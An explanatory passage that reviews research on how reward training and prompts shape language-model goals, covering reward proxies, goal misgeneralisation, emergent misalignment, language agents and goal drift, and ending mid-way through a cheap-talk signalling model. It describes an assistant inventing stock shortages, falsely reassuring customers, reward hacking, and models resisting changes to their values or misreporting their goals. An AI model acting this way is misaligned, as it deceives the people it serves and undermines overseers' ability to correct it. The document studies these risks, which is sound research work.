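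Suppose the assistant writes 16 letters and only one, which falsely claims a shortage, brings an order. That letter gets a result of about 3.9 and each of the others about −0.26, so training makes the lie more likely. If none of the letters brings an order, every result is zero and the group provides no basis for favoring any of them.

When the invented shortage has a starting probability of 0.001, about 1.6% of groups contain at least one letter that uses it. That is enough for training to begin reinforcing the lie, and each success makes the next more likely. When the starting probability is one in a billion, a developer who sampled 100,000 letters would have about one chance in 10,000 of seeing the lie. The lie may be part of the best policy, but it would almost certainly never earn a reward. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes the same problem in mathematics, where a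 model that cannot sample a correct solution gets no reward signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds that a model learns nothing from the problems for which it most needs new methods.

Developers can get around this in several ways. They can write a few hundred letters about invented shortages and fine-tune the model on them, which makes the model more likely to write such letters, so developers don't have to wait for one to appear. They can also use records of what people have done. Levine describes a technical-support agent trained on the work of human experts, some charming and some technically skilled. An algorithm that learns which actions lead to good situations could combine one expert's way of calming a customer with another's knowledge of display drivers, and solve a case that neither expert had solved.

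A graded reward also helps. If exaggerations brought small orders, training would make them more common. Because the same weights produce all the assistant's letters, training would probably make bolder exaggerations more common too, until some letters contained outright inventions. The paperclip reward is graded because it rises with the number of paperclips, whereas the factoring task gives no reward for partial success.

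How hard a behaviour is to find therefore depends on how rare it is in the base model and whether there are rewarded steps on the way to it. Neither has much to do with whether the behaviour is harmful. Lying to customers, for example, is likely to be easier to find than factorising 2,000-digit numbers, because human writing contains many such lies and hardly any such factorisations.

### Whether training can go beyond the base model

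An objective may also require skills that the base model lacks. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can build new skills or only makes existing ones more reliable. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts, so a large k reveals abilities that the model shows only occasionally.

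In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models from the Qwen and Llama families with versions that developers had trained to reach correct answers. The trained versions solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models solved more when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. In another run, the share of training problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

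Yue and colleagues read a base model's reasoning behind its correct answers to 25 very hard school-level problems and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. They concluded that the base model sets the upper limit on what a model trained on a reward can do. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning beat its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues also argued that the reward-trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models, but part of the evidence for this comes from only two problems.

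Liu and colleagues took the opposite view in *ProRL* (2025). As Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe summarise it in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), prolonged training can make a model solve some problems that the base model could not, even with extensive sampling. Abdulsalam and colleagues then tested the question in a setting where they could check every step. They trained a small network from scratch on chains of string rewrites, in which one letter expands into several or several contract into one. They then rewarded it only for reducing a long string to the right single letter. On the harder problems, the ordinary method took more steps than the network had room to write.

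Before reinforcement learning, the network solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterward, it solved problems of this kind within 16 attempts, using shortcuts that combined several steps into one. For example, if the grammar turns "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the network could turn "bae" straight into "a", a move that had never appeared in its original training. The original training still mattered a great deal. Networks that had seen enough contractions, but too few in a row, did not develop the shortcuts in the same way.

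Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logic circuits. They first trained it on examples of single steps. After this, it rarely solved circuits that were too long to simplify in a single step, even in 1,024 attempts. They then applied reinforcement learning and tested the model on four groups of 40 circuits, with 16 attempts per circuit. It solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits, from the easiest group to the hardest.

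Later work on ordinary benchmarks suggests that both camps are partly right. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems. On mathematics tests, the trained models usually did better than their base models on the first attempt but worse within 1,024 attempts. But on a planning task called BoxNet, where the base model seldom succeeded, the Qwen model's success rate rose after training from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% within 1,024 attempts.

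Cheng and colleagues also sorted Qwen's solutions by strategy. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's replies used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 replies to the same question. Those strategies weren't necessarily new, since a strategy that the base model uses 1% of the time would be missing from 16 replies about 85% of the time. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can by itself widen or narrow the range of problems it solves in a limited number of attempts.

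Reinforcement learning can produce a large gain through small changes to a model's output. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied 120 problems from a demanding American school competition, on which reinforcement learning had raised a Qwen model's first-attempt score from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the solutions but used the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed, about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright" recovered 35% by itself. Exaggerating the base model's own preferences, without using any reward, brought no consistent gain on these problems.

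The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because "beyond the base model" can mean different things. Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a reply that has exactly zero probability, but language models hardly ever rule a reply out completely, and 1,024 failed attempts aren't enough to tell an impossible solution from a one-in-a-million one. Developers care more about whether training can make a behaviour reliable when the base model almost never produces it. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that it can when the base model has the components and the reward favours combining them. A paperclip assistant might learn to run a long sales campaign in the same way, by combining flattery, discounts and well-timed reminders, all of which people write about at length. An objective that required a skill whose components the base model lacked would be much harder to reach by reward alone.

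### What training leaves in place

Training on one score also changes how a model performs on other tasks. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) states in its subtitle that online reinforcement learning "forgets less". The comparison by Cheng and colleagues partly supports this. When they trained the Gemma model on worked solutions to mathematics problems, it got worse on every test outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning did less damage overall, but on many of those tests the Qwen and Gemma models' scores changed in opposite directions, even though both models had trained on the same problems.

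This explanation fits the reward formula. Reinforcement learning favours every strategy that earns the reward and keeps the base model's preferences among them, while imitation favours only the strategies in the examples. But reinforcement learning can still suppress a strategy that earns nothing in training, even if another task needs it. For example, an assistant rewarded only for winning orders could lose its ability to write a good letter of apology if apologies never led to an order.

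*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that models also tend to return to what they learned first, a property it calls elasticity. The paper measures how well a model fits a text by how much the model can compress it, because better predictions let the text be stored in fewer bits. When further training disturbs a model, the larger a dataset is, the less the model's compression of it changes. Fine-tuning datasets are tiny compared with the original training text, so a disturbed model tends to lose the effects of fine-tuning and keep those of its original training. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more original training data. The theory depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and the researchers did not test elasticity systematically throughout training because of the cost.

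*Language Models Resist Alignment* is mainly about the fragility of safety training, but elasticity would apply just as much to fine-tuning for a strange purpose. If developers taught an assistant to invent shortages in its letters and then trained it on unrelated office work, it might slip back towards writing ordinary letters, most of which are honest. Elasticity makes it harder to keep a model fitted to an unusual objective, but it does not stop developers from fitting the model or repeating the training.

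### Objectives with only a stand-in score

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and for many objectives nobody can supply the right one. The outcome may come too late, as with paperclips ordered over the next thousand years, or it may be hidden. Levine suggests that developers could train a support agent directly on resolving customers' problems, "or at least the customer's belief that their issue has been resolved". The belief is much easier to measure, because the company only has to ask, but a measure of this kind is a proxy for the intended objective.

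Suppose that 60% of a support agent's replies solve the problem, 39% do nothing useful, and 1% convince the customer that the problem is solved when it isn't. Customers rate their satisfaction from 0 to 1. Real solutions get 0.8 on average, because some customers remain doubtful, false reassurance gets 0.95 and useless replies get 0. The reward formula then gives these results:

| | Base model | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
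|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Falsely reassures | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Does nothing useful | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average satisfaction | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

With β = 0.1, the stand-in works well and the agent solves far more problems than before. Lowering β to 0.02 raises satisfaction further, but the agent then solves almost no problems. A developer who saw only satisfaction, in the bottom row, would prefer the agent in the last column.

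In most chatbot training, the reward comes from a model that stands in for human raters' judgements. Korbak and colleagues note that models can learn to exploit errors in a reward model, and that raters often disagree. Pairs of raters agreed on only 68% of comparisons in one well-known project and 72% in another. Replacing the raters with a language model introduces other biases. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two summaries was better, it favoured longer and more repetitive ones than people did, until the researchers also asked for conciseness.

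When a developer wants sound reasoning, a correct answer can be only a proxy for it. In the string-rewriting experiment, a network could take an invalid step and still earn the reward if it ended on the right letter. Networks trained only to imitate their own successful attempts learned many such steps. Reinforcement learning filtered most of them out, because they were also common in failed attempts. The results in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) suggest that rewarding correct answers is not enough to prevent two faults in a language model's written reasoning. Even when the answer is right, the reasoning may be too vague for a reader to check, or it may be clear but have no influence on the answer.

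The divergence penalty limits how far a model can exploit a stand-in, but it doesn't turn the stand-in into the real objective. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports a finding that an explicit penalty increases the stand-in reward for the same divergence, but not the true reward. To choose a safe β for the support agent, the company would have to know how many problems the agent really solved, and it lacked that measurement to begin with.

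## Which goals models show when given unusual objectives

A high score in training doesn't show which goal a model pursues, so researchers have to test the model in new situations where different goals would lead to different behaviour. They have tested models rewarded for selfishness or for following a moral rule, models fine-tuned on bad conduct in one narrow area, and agents given a goal in their instructions.

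### Selfish and moral rewards in a repeated game

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained copies of Gemma2-2b-it, a small chatbot model with about two billion weights, on conflicting rewards and compared the results. The model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. The prompt listed these payoffs but called the moves "action1" and "action2" and didn't name the game, so that the model couldn't simply repeat what it had read about the prisoner's dilemma. In the main experiments, the opponent played tit for tat, copying the model's last move.

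| Reward | How it works | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | The model's own points | To defect |
| Rule-based | A loss of 3 for defecting against an opponent who has just cooperated | To keep the rule nearly always, and to cooperate more generally |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together | To cooperate |
| Selfish plus rule | The model's own points, minus 3 for breaking the rule | To cooperate about half the time while keeping the rule |

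Every copy received the same prompt, which asked for the action that would earn the highest score, so the differences in behaviour came from the rewards. Tennant and colleagues also trained a model on the selfish reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral one for another 500, and it became much more cooperative. At the end of training it was still slightly less cooperative than models that had received only the moral reward, but in later tests it played much as they did.

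These results support step 3 of the argument, at least for a simple task with two possible answers. But the selfish model learned the best move for each round taken separately and missed the policy that earns more in the long run, probably because training scored its moves one at a time. Defecting earns one point more than cooperating in any single round, whatever the opponent does, but against tit for tat, a player who always defects soon gets 1 point a round, while one who always cooperates gets 3.

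Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games with different payoffs and new names for the moves. The rule-based model almost never defected against a cooperator in any of them. The utilitarian model almost always cooperated, even in a game where the highest joint total required defection. This is because in the prisoner's dilemma, on which it was trained, cooperating raises the joint total by 2 points whatever the opponent does (from 4 to 6 or from 2 to 4), so a model that always cooperated would have earned exactly the same reward as one that maximised the total. Tennant and colleagues also suggest that the model may have been unable to take its opponent's previous move into account.

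Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that a system competently pursues an unintended goal outside its training conditions. The paperclip assistant that learned to report low stock instead of seeking orders would be another case.

Some of what the models learned was tied to particular words. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2" after training, the models' behaviour changed, because they had learned what each word stood for and could not reverse it. The models also tended to repeat their usual choices when unrelated prompts offered the same two words without any payoffs. The rule-based model kept its rule under new names, so it had learned something more general than a preference for one word. It is harder to tell whether it had learned a moral rule or a habit of matching the opponent's last move, because both lead to the same choice whenever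 the opponent has cooperated.

### Which goal a system learns when several would do

Almost any reward fits several goals, so it would help to know which one training tends to produce. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in networks simple enough to train in large numbers. Their agents see a small maze as an image and earn a reward for reaching an object, such as a red cross. An agent trained this way might have learned to seek red things, crosses, or any object. Brown and Young trained 108 agents, each on either one object or two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

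The agents' preferences between objects they had never seen together were mostly consistent, although nothing in the training required this. For each agent, Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give every object a single score. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence and the colour black the weakest, although every feature of the goal had counted equally towards the reward.

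Goals from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value to the agent depends on the values of its features. In a simplified version,

$$v(\text{red cross}) = w_{\text{red}} + w_{\text{cross}},$$

and training on an object raises the values of its colour and shape equally until their sum reaches a target. Let the target be 2 and let every feature start at zero. Training on red crosses gives red and cross a value of 1 each. If training then switches to black crosses, the new goal already has a value of 1 from its shape, so black and cross each need to rise by only 0.5. The agent now values a black cross at 2 and a red cross at 2.5. It reliably reaches black crosses when they are the only objects around, but it would prefer its old goal if both were present.

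The example reproduces three of the patterns Brown and Young observed. An old value (red) survives, a repeated one (cross) grows stronger, and a new one (black) ends up weaker than it would have been without the earlier training. In their full model, some features gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another. They fitted this model only to agents with one stage of training, but it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order mattered less than the example suggests.

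These agents had no language and no training on human writing, and Brown and Young trained each with only one random seed. They are still a useful comparison for the paperclip assistant. A developer who rewards a language model for orders is adding a late stage to a very long training history. A high score wouldn't show that the earlier values were gone, because the assistant may never have had to choose between the old goal and the new one during training.

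### When narrow training spreads

A language model has also learned from human text which kinds of behaviour tend to go together. Suppose developers fine-tune the assistant only on letters that report made-up shortages. The assistant might begin to give harmful medical advice, even though neither the examples nor the loss concerns medicine. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, which *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines as misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on a narrow task.

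One explanation builds on Andreas's argument that a base model, in predicting text, can infer what sort of person wrote the preceding words. A writer who lies to customers is more likely than most to be callous in other ways. Training that makes the lies more probable may therefore strengthen whatever part of the model represents callous writers, and the effects would appear in answers on every subject. A version of this idea appears in the title of *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). A subspace is a set of directions in the model's internal activity, and "pre-existing" means the model had it before the narrow training.

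Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found evidence that the model's state before narrow fine-tuning matters. They recorded its internal activity as it read the test questions before that fine-tuning, and from this they could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This worked with recordings from both the original pretrained model and the version trained to follow instructions. Successful prediction doesn't establish cause, but this result would be hard to explain if fine-tuning simply replaced whatever was there before with a new goal.

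A more direct test is to change what a model reads and see whether its behavior changes. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) discusses such an experiment on reward hacking, or gaming a reward. Researchers trained models on documents claiming that AI models tend to reward hack, and the models then reward hacked more. Kokotajlo calls the result preliminary but takes it to support the theory that a base model learns to play many characters and later training fixes one of them in place. If so, a model could pick up goals from science fiction about powerful machines, unless later training removed them.

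Attempts to repeat the central finding have had mixed results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Both had more than 200 billion weights, and larger models tended to show a stronger effect (a correlation of 0.67). The models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. Where developers could not stop early, a lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights smaller, removed 76.5% of the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a 2025 study by Dickson in which far fewer than 1% of answers from fine-tuned open models were misaligned, though this was still about ten times the rate before fine-tuning.

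These findings can be reconciled with another result from Zhang and colleagues, who varied the training schedule and did not find a good way to learn the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere. They compared runs with a similar or lower training loss, whereas early stopping accepts a worse fit. A developer may therefore be able to train a good paperclip seller without the side effects, but perhaps only by giving up the last few per cent of the score.

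Emergent misalignment is also hard to measure. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little corrective training quickly reverses the damage, but most of this apparent recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for response length. Domingues and colleagues add that results on the usual tests depend heavily on a small set of questions and on the choice of judge, and that a loss of ability can register as misalignment. They tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour across eight models and 13 training sets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave badly in very different ways. This fits poorly with the idea that any bad example brings out the same evil character.

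Correcting the behaviour may also hide part of it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes work by Dubiński and colleagues on three methods for preventing emergent misalignment. All three reduced it, but some remained in particular contexts, and some of the prompts that triggered it were entirely harmless. Another method, inoculation, adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model links the behaviour to the instruction. Models trained this way can still be led back to the behaviour. In separate experiments that did not involve emergent misalignment, inoculation made two of six models more willing to misbehave when explicitly asked to.

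Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always cause emergent misalignment, and its absence from small models is weak evidence about large ones. When it does occur, developers have taught the behaviour they scored but have also changed behaviour they didn't score. The training examples alone don't determine those other changes, so they must also depend on what the model learned earlier, which for a language model came mostly from human text.

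### Goals written in plain words

Developers can also give an agent a written goal without changing the model's weights. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that agents built this way are much safer than agents trained on a reward. They use "language agent" narrowly, for a system that keeps its beliefs, desires and plans in text files and repeatedly calls a language model to process them. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, where each character has a written backstory, a running record of memories and a daily plan. One character, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day asking his neighbours for their votes.

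They argue that a written goal avoids three problems with training on a reward. First, developers often reward the wrong thing. Researchers who wanted a robot to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. A language agent could read "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" and use its model's common sense. Second, a written goal reduces the risk of goal misgeneralisation, because an agent told to open chests can work out that spare keys are useless. Third, people can read the agent's files to see what it is trying to do.

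In response to the worry that the underlying model might have its own goals, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that it receives isolated prompts and isn't told that its answers control an agent. Its weights don't change while the agent runs, so a long-term plot would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where people could read it. They start from an earlier estimate that, if people build human-level AI, the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of it is about 10%. This falls to 1.9% or 0.05%, depending on how much safer they assume language agents are. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose these reductions themselves, so the lower figures illustrate their argument but don't add evidence for it.

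One reader objected that developers already train models with human feedback on fairly long tasks, and would later train special versions for agents. Such a model could learn that it was controlling an agent and acquire a goal in its weights that generalised badly. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answered that they don't mean systems in which a model is trained to act as an agent and then left to operate by itself. They claimed only that some ways of building a language agent are safer. The reader accepted that this might be true, but doubted that companies would use only the safer design.

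Brown and Young describe reinforcement learning, both from human feedback and on tasks with checkable answers, as a normal part of training the most advanced systems. A goal written in a file then has to compete with whatever goals the model picked up in training. Even if the weights stay fixed, training has already shaped how the model interprets the file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention that InstructGPT, which was trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions, also explained how to steal without getting caught. If a model has learned helpfulness without its intended limits, writing "be helpful" in a file will not add them.

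Their argument about common sense is stronger. A capable model given the goal "Get the manager to order more paperclips" would rarely treat a thousand cancelled orders as success, and a developer can add "without lying to her". The goal would still leave some cases unclear, such as whether the assistant may log in as the manager. But in ordinary cases, a written goal, unlike a count of orders, lets developers use the model's knowledge of what people mean.

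### How well agents keep a written goal

Giving an agent a safe goal is of little use if the agent gradually stops following it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested four models from 2024 for this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, presented at a 2025 conference on AI and ethics. Each model managed a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The available shares made the two goals conflict. During the simulation, the model received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but never directly told it to switch.

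The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. If an agent put 80% of its budget into shares that suited its goal when left alone, and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, all the models drifted:

| Assigned goal | Pressure towards | Drift scores |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profits | Lower emissions | 0.51 to 0.93 |
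| Minimise emissions | Higher profits | 0.25 to 0.37 |

The difference between the rows could mean that training had left the models with a preference for lower emissions. Arike and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, because the messages in the two versions also differed. While designing the experiment, they noticed that messages appealing to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty worked best. An email arguing that higher profits would help pension funds influenced the agents more than a blunt demand did. This informal observation suggests that the chatbot's earlier training still affected how it handled an assigned goal.

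Drift fell significantly for every model when stronger instructions described profit or low emissions as the agent's "one and only goal". So instructions alone can hold an agent to a goal narrower than its usual behaviour, at least if it can keep doing what it did at the start.

Agents had more trouble changing course. In another version, the agent's lasting goal was to minimise emissions, but it was instructed to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to sell its high-emission shares and return to its real goal. Most models drifted more the longer the profit phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right shares in all 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit. The agents generally failed more often by keeping old shares than by buying the wrong new ones.

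Arike and colleagues tested several explanations for the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with a single repeated token of the same total length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. Clearing the agents' message history but keeping the same complicated set of shares also removed the trend towards more drift. But when they replaced the agents' earlier messages with random strings, the agents did worse as the number of strings increased. This suggests the agents tended to continue the pattern of their past outputs, even a meaningless one. Most of the correlations in this test weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

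The explanation is plausible for a system that began by learning to continue text. If a paperclip assistant had months of its own honest stock reports in its context, they might make its next letter more likely to be honest, while a long record of lies would make it less likely.

The researchers also asked each agent to state its goal at the end. Agents that had drifted further generally stated a drifted goal more often, which supports Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's hope that people can find out what an agent wants by reading what it writes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. In the hardest version of the test, it kept enough of its old shares to score 0.72 for failing to sell, but it still stated its original goal every time, so anyone reading only its statements would have missed the problem.

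These experiments can't show how well current models would do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already close to the best possible score on most of the tests, and Arike and colleagues advise against using them to compare later frontier models. The experiments also tested only goals given in a prompt. A goal learned through training might be either more or less stable.

### Where an agent's goals might come from

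An agent built on a language model could get its goal from the text it first learned to predict, from later training on examples or rewards, or from its instructions. The goal could also change as the agent works. An agent that has learned to examine the reason for each subtask might also examine the reason for the task itself. If it keeps notes, its conclusion could affect what it does next week. A change in belief can also alter an agent's behavior without changing its goal. For example, an assistant told to help "the manager" will act differently if it concludes that the purchasing software now fills that role.

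Kokotajlo imagines a future system called Agent-3 that can do the work of a human research engineer. Its company trains it mostly on computer tasks, with some training on written principles. He groups the possible outcomes by what Agent-3 ends up pursuing. He and two colleagues estimated how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in its behaviour. Their estimates add up to more than 100% because a system may have several goals.

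| Source of the goal | What the paperclip assistant might pursue | Kokotajlo | Colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | What its written principles state, even where the developers meant something else | 25% | 5%, 40% |
| Developers' intentions | What the developers meant, even where the principles state something else | 15% | 30%, 40% |
| A distorted version of either | "Honesty" that allows misleading but true statements | 70% | 40%, 50% |
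| Reward | High scores, or whatever would have earned them in training | 50% | 5%, 20% |
| Proxies | Something that usually went with reward, such as influence over the manager | 50% | 80%, 50% |
| Anything else | A role from fiction, or a moral view it reached by reasoning | 50% | 90%, 50% |

The estimates are guesses, as Kokotajlo says, but the large disagreements are informative. One forecaster gives the reward hypothesis 50% and another gives it 5%. The argument for it is that a system with any other goal will sometimes pass up reward, and training will then weaken that goal until only the pursuit of reward is left. Kokotajlo lists several replies. Conflicts between the other goal and reward may be too rare to matter during finite training. Another goal may also match reward so reliably that training never separates the two, as always cooperating did for the utilitarian model. Finally,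 people also learn through reinforcement, but few care mainly about being reinforced.

All three forecasters gave a probability of at least 80% to a conditional mixture, in which the system pursues one goal in some circumstances and another in others. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment of this kind, triggered by particular prompts. A system might also weigh its goals against each other, as appeared to happen in the model rewarded both for earning points for itself and for keeping a rule. Conditional goals are harder to detect, because a developer can test an assistant many times without encountering the circumstances that change its behaviour.

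### Can enough training install any goal?

The experiments are consistent with two views. One is that developers can give a model any goal with enough training, and the failures only show that they trained too little or on too narrow a range of situations. The other is that what the model learned from human text continues to shape the result however developers train it.

Tennant and colleagues' results support the first view. The same model became selfish and then cooperative as the reward changed, and nothing in its knowledge of human writing prevented either. The utilitarian model's mistake could also be fixed simply by adding training games in which cooperation lowers the joint total, so that always cooperating earned less reward. But this remedy works only for differences that the developers think of. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report a maze experiment in which an agent learned to go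 to the corner where its target, a piece of cheese, usually was. It kept some of this habit even after the researchers had varied the cheese's position in training.

The evidence for the second view comes mainly from emergent misalignment and from the documents about reward hacking. In both, how a model behaved in situations that nobody had scored seems to follow associations it had learned from text. There is also some evidence that values can be hard to replace. Arike and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Greenblatt and others, in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without any prompt telling them to. Kokotajlo interprets this as some version of the developer's written principles having "stuck", though not the intended version. This is awkward for both views, because developers had installed something durable, which supports the first, but it was not quite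 what they wanted and would get in the way of the next goal they tried to install.

The phrase "enough training" also makes the first view hard to refute, since its defenders can always say a model needed more. The view would be easier to test if they said how much training a goal should need, and in how many kinds of situation. Researchers could then train a large model to seek paperclip orders in many different jobs, and test it in an unfamiliar job where seeking orders conflicted with something people value. None of the experiments described here did this. Tennant and colleagues used a small model and a single game, while researchers studying emergent misalignment trained models on narrow tasks and looked for general misconduct, not one particular goal.

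If the second view is right, it still gives little reason to hope that language models will reject harmful purposes. Human text contains swindlers and tyrants as well as honest people, and emergent misalignment suggests that a model can draw on the swindlers after quite limited training. Goals, like single behaviours, would be easier to install if people had often written about them. For example, greed would be easier to install in an assistant than caring only about the number of paperclips, because people have written about both but much more often about greed.

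## Meaning as coordination between agents with common interests

An assistant that has learned to seek paperclip orders still has to get them from a manager who reads its letters. According to the coordination objection, an agent whose goal sets it against its readers could make its words useless. The objection relies on the idea that meaning comes from coordination, which the philosopher David Lewis illustrated in *Convention* (1969) with a game of arbitrary signals.

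### How a flag comes to mean "low stock"

Suppose a storekeeper sees whether the stock of paperclips is low or full, and each is equally likely. He can raise a red flag or a blue one. A buyer in another building sees only the flag, and either orders more or waits. Each earns a point if she orders when stock is low or waits when it is full, and nothing otherwise.

The storekeeper has four possible rules, since he can use either flag for each state of the stock. The buyer also has four, so there are 16 pairs of rules. Two pairs always succeed, two always fail, and the other twelve succeed half the time. In one successful pair, the storekeeper raises red when stock is low, and the buyer orders when she sees it. In the other, he raises red when stock is full, and she waits when she sees it. Red therefore means "low stock" in the first pair and "full stock" in the second. It has a meaning because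 the players follow matching rules, and they keep to those rules because either would lose points by changing alone.

They can also get stuck in a pattern that conveys nothing. If the storekeeper always raises red and the buyer always orders, neither gains by changing alone. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, defines it as an equilibrium where the sender's signal doesn't depend on what he knows and the receiver's response doesn't depend on the signal.

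The players don't need to agree on a code beforehand. The philosopher Brian Skyrms has studied how signals can acquire meaning through trial and error. Suppose the storekeeper has an urn for each state of the stock, with one red and one blue ball, and draws a ball to choose his flag. The buyer has an urn for each flag, with one ball for ordering and one for waiting. They put each ball back after drawing it, and after a success they also add another of the same kind.

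Suppose their first success is an order on a low-stock day with a red flag. The buyer will now order on red two times in three. The next time stock is full, she would wait only one time in three on seeing a red flag, but still half the time on seeing a blue one. Blue is now more likely than red to lead to success on full days, by three to two, so it tends to gain balls faster, and one lucky order has begun to give both flags a meaning.

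Reinforcement learning works on a language model in a similar way, making whatever precedes a reward more likely. But the code depends on both players' rewards. If the storekeeper earned a point for every order, raising red would earn him points on full days too. He would raise it more and more often regardless of stock, and the buyer would learn less from it.

Lewis also asked what makes a whole language the language of a particular community. According to Keiser's *Non-Ideal Foundations of Language*, he answered that the community's members take part in conventions of truthfulness and trust. Speakers say what they believe and hearers believe what they hear, because everyone has an interest in getting information.

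Paul Grice, another philosopher, used cooperation to explain how people understand individual remarks. Suppose the manager asks how many paperclips are left and the assistant answers, "There is one box in the cupboard." She will conclude that there are no others, because a cooperative speaker would have mentioned them. If there are ten more boxes in the basement, the answer is true but misleads her, and it does so only because she assumes that the assistant is trying to help.

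### What a biased assistant can tell a wary manager

The storekeeper and the buyer want exactly the same thing. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied what happens when the better-informed sender wants something slightly different from the receiver. They modeled cheap talk, messages that are free to send and affect the players only through what the receiver does next. Most business letters are roughly cheap talk. The economists Farrell and Rabin suspect that people share most information without costly signals or prices.

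*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out a version that we can apply to the paperclip assistant. The firm's true need, $\theta$, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for 1,000 boxes. Only the assistant knows $\theta$. If the manager orders $a$, her loss is $(\theta-a)^2$ and the assistant's loss is $(\theta+b-a)^2$. She wants to order exactly what the firm needs, and the assistant wants her to order $b$ more.

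Suppose $b$ is 0.05, or 50 boxes. If the manager believed exact figures, an assistant that knew the need was 400 would report 450. A manager who expected this would subtract 50, which would give the assistant a reason to report 500, so no exact report is stable. A vague report can be stable because the assistant could exaggerate only by moving up a whole category, which may lead to a larger order than even the assistant wants.

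Divide the range into intervals with cut-points $\theta_0=0,\ \theta_1,\ \dots,\ \theta_N=1$, and let the assistant reveal only which interval contains the need. The manager's best order is the midpoint of that interval. When the need falls exactly on a cut-point, the assistant must have no preference between the two neighbouring messages, so its ideal order must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

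$$\theta_n+b=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\theta_{n-1}+\theta_n}{2}+\frac{\theta_n+\theta_{n+1}}{2}\right).$$

Rearranging gives

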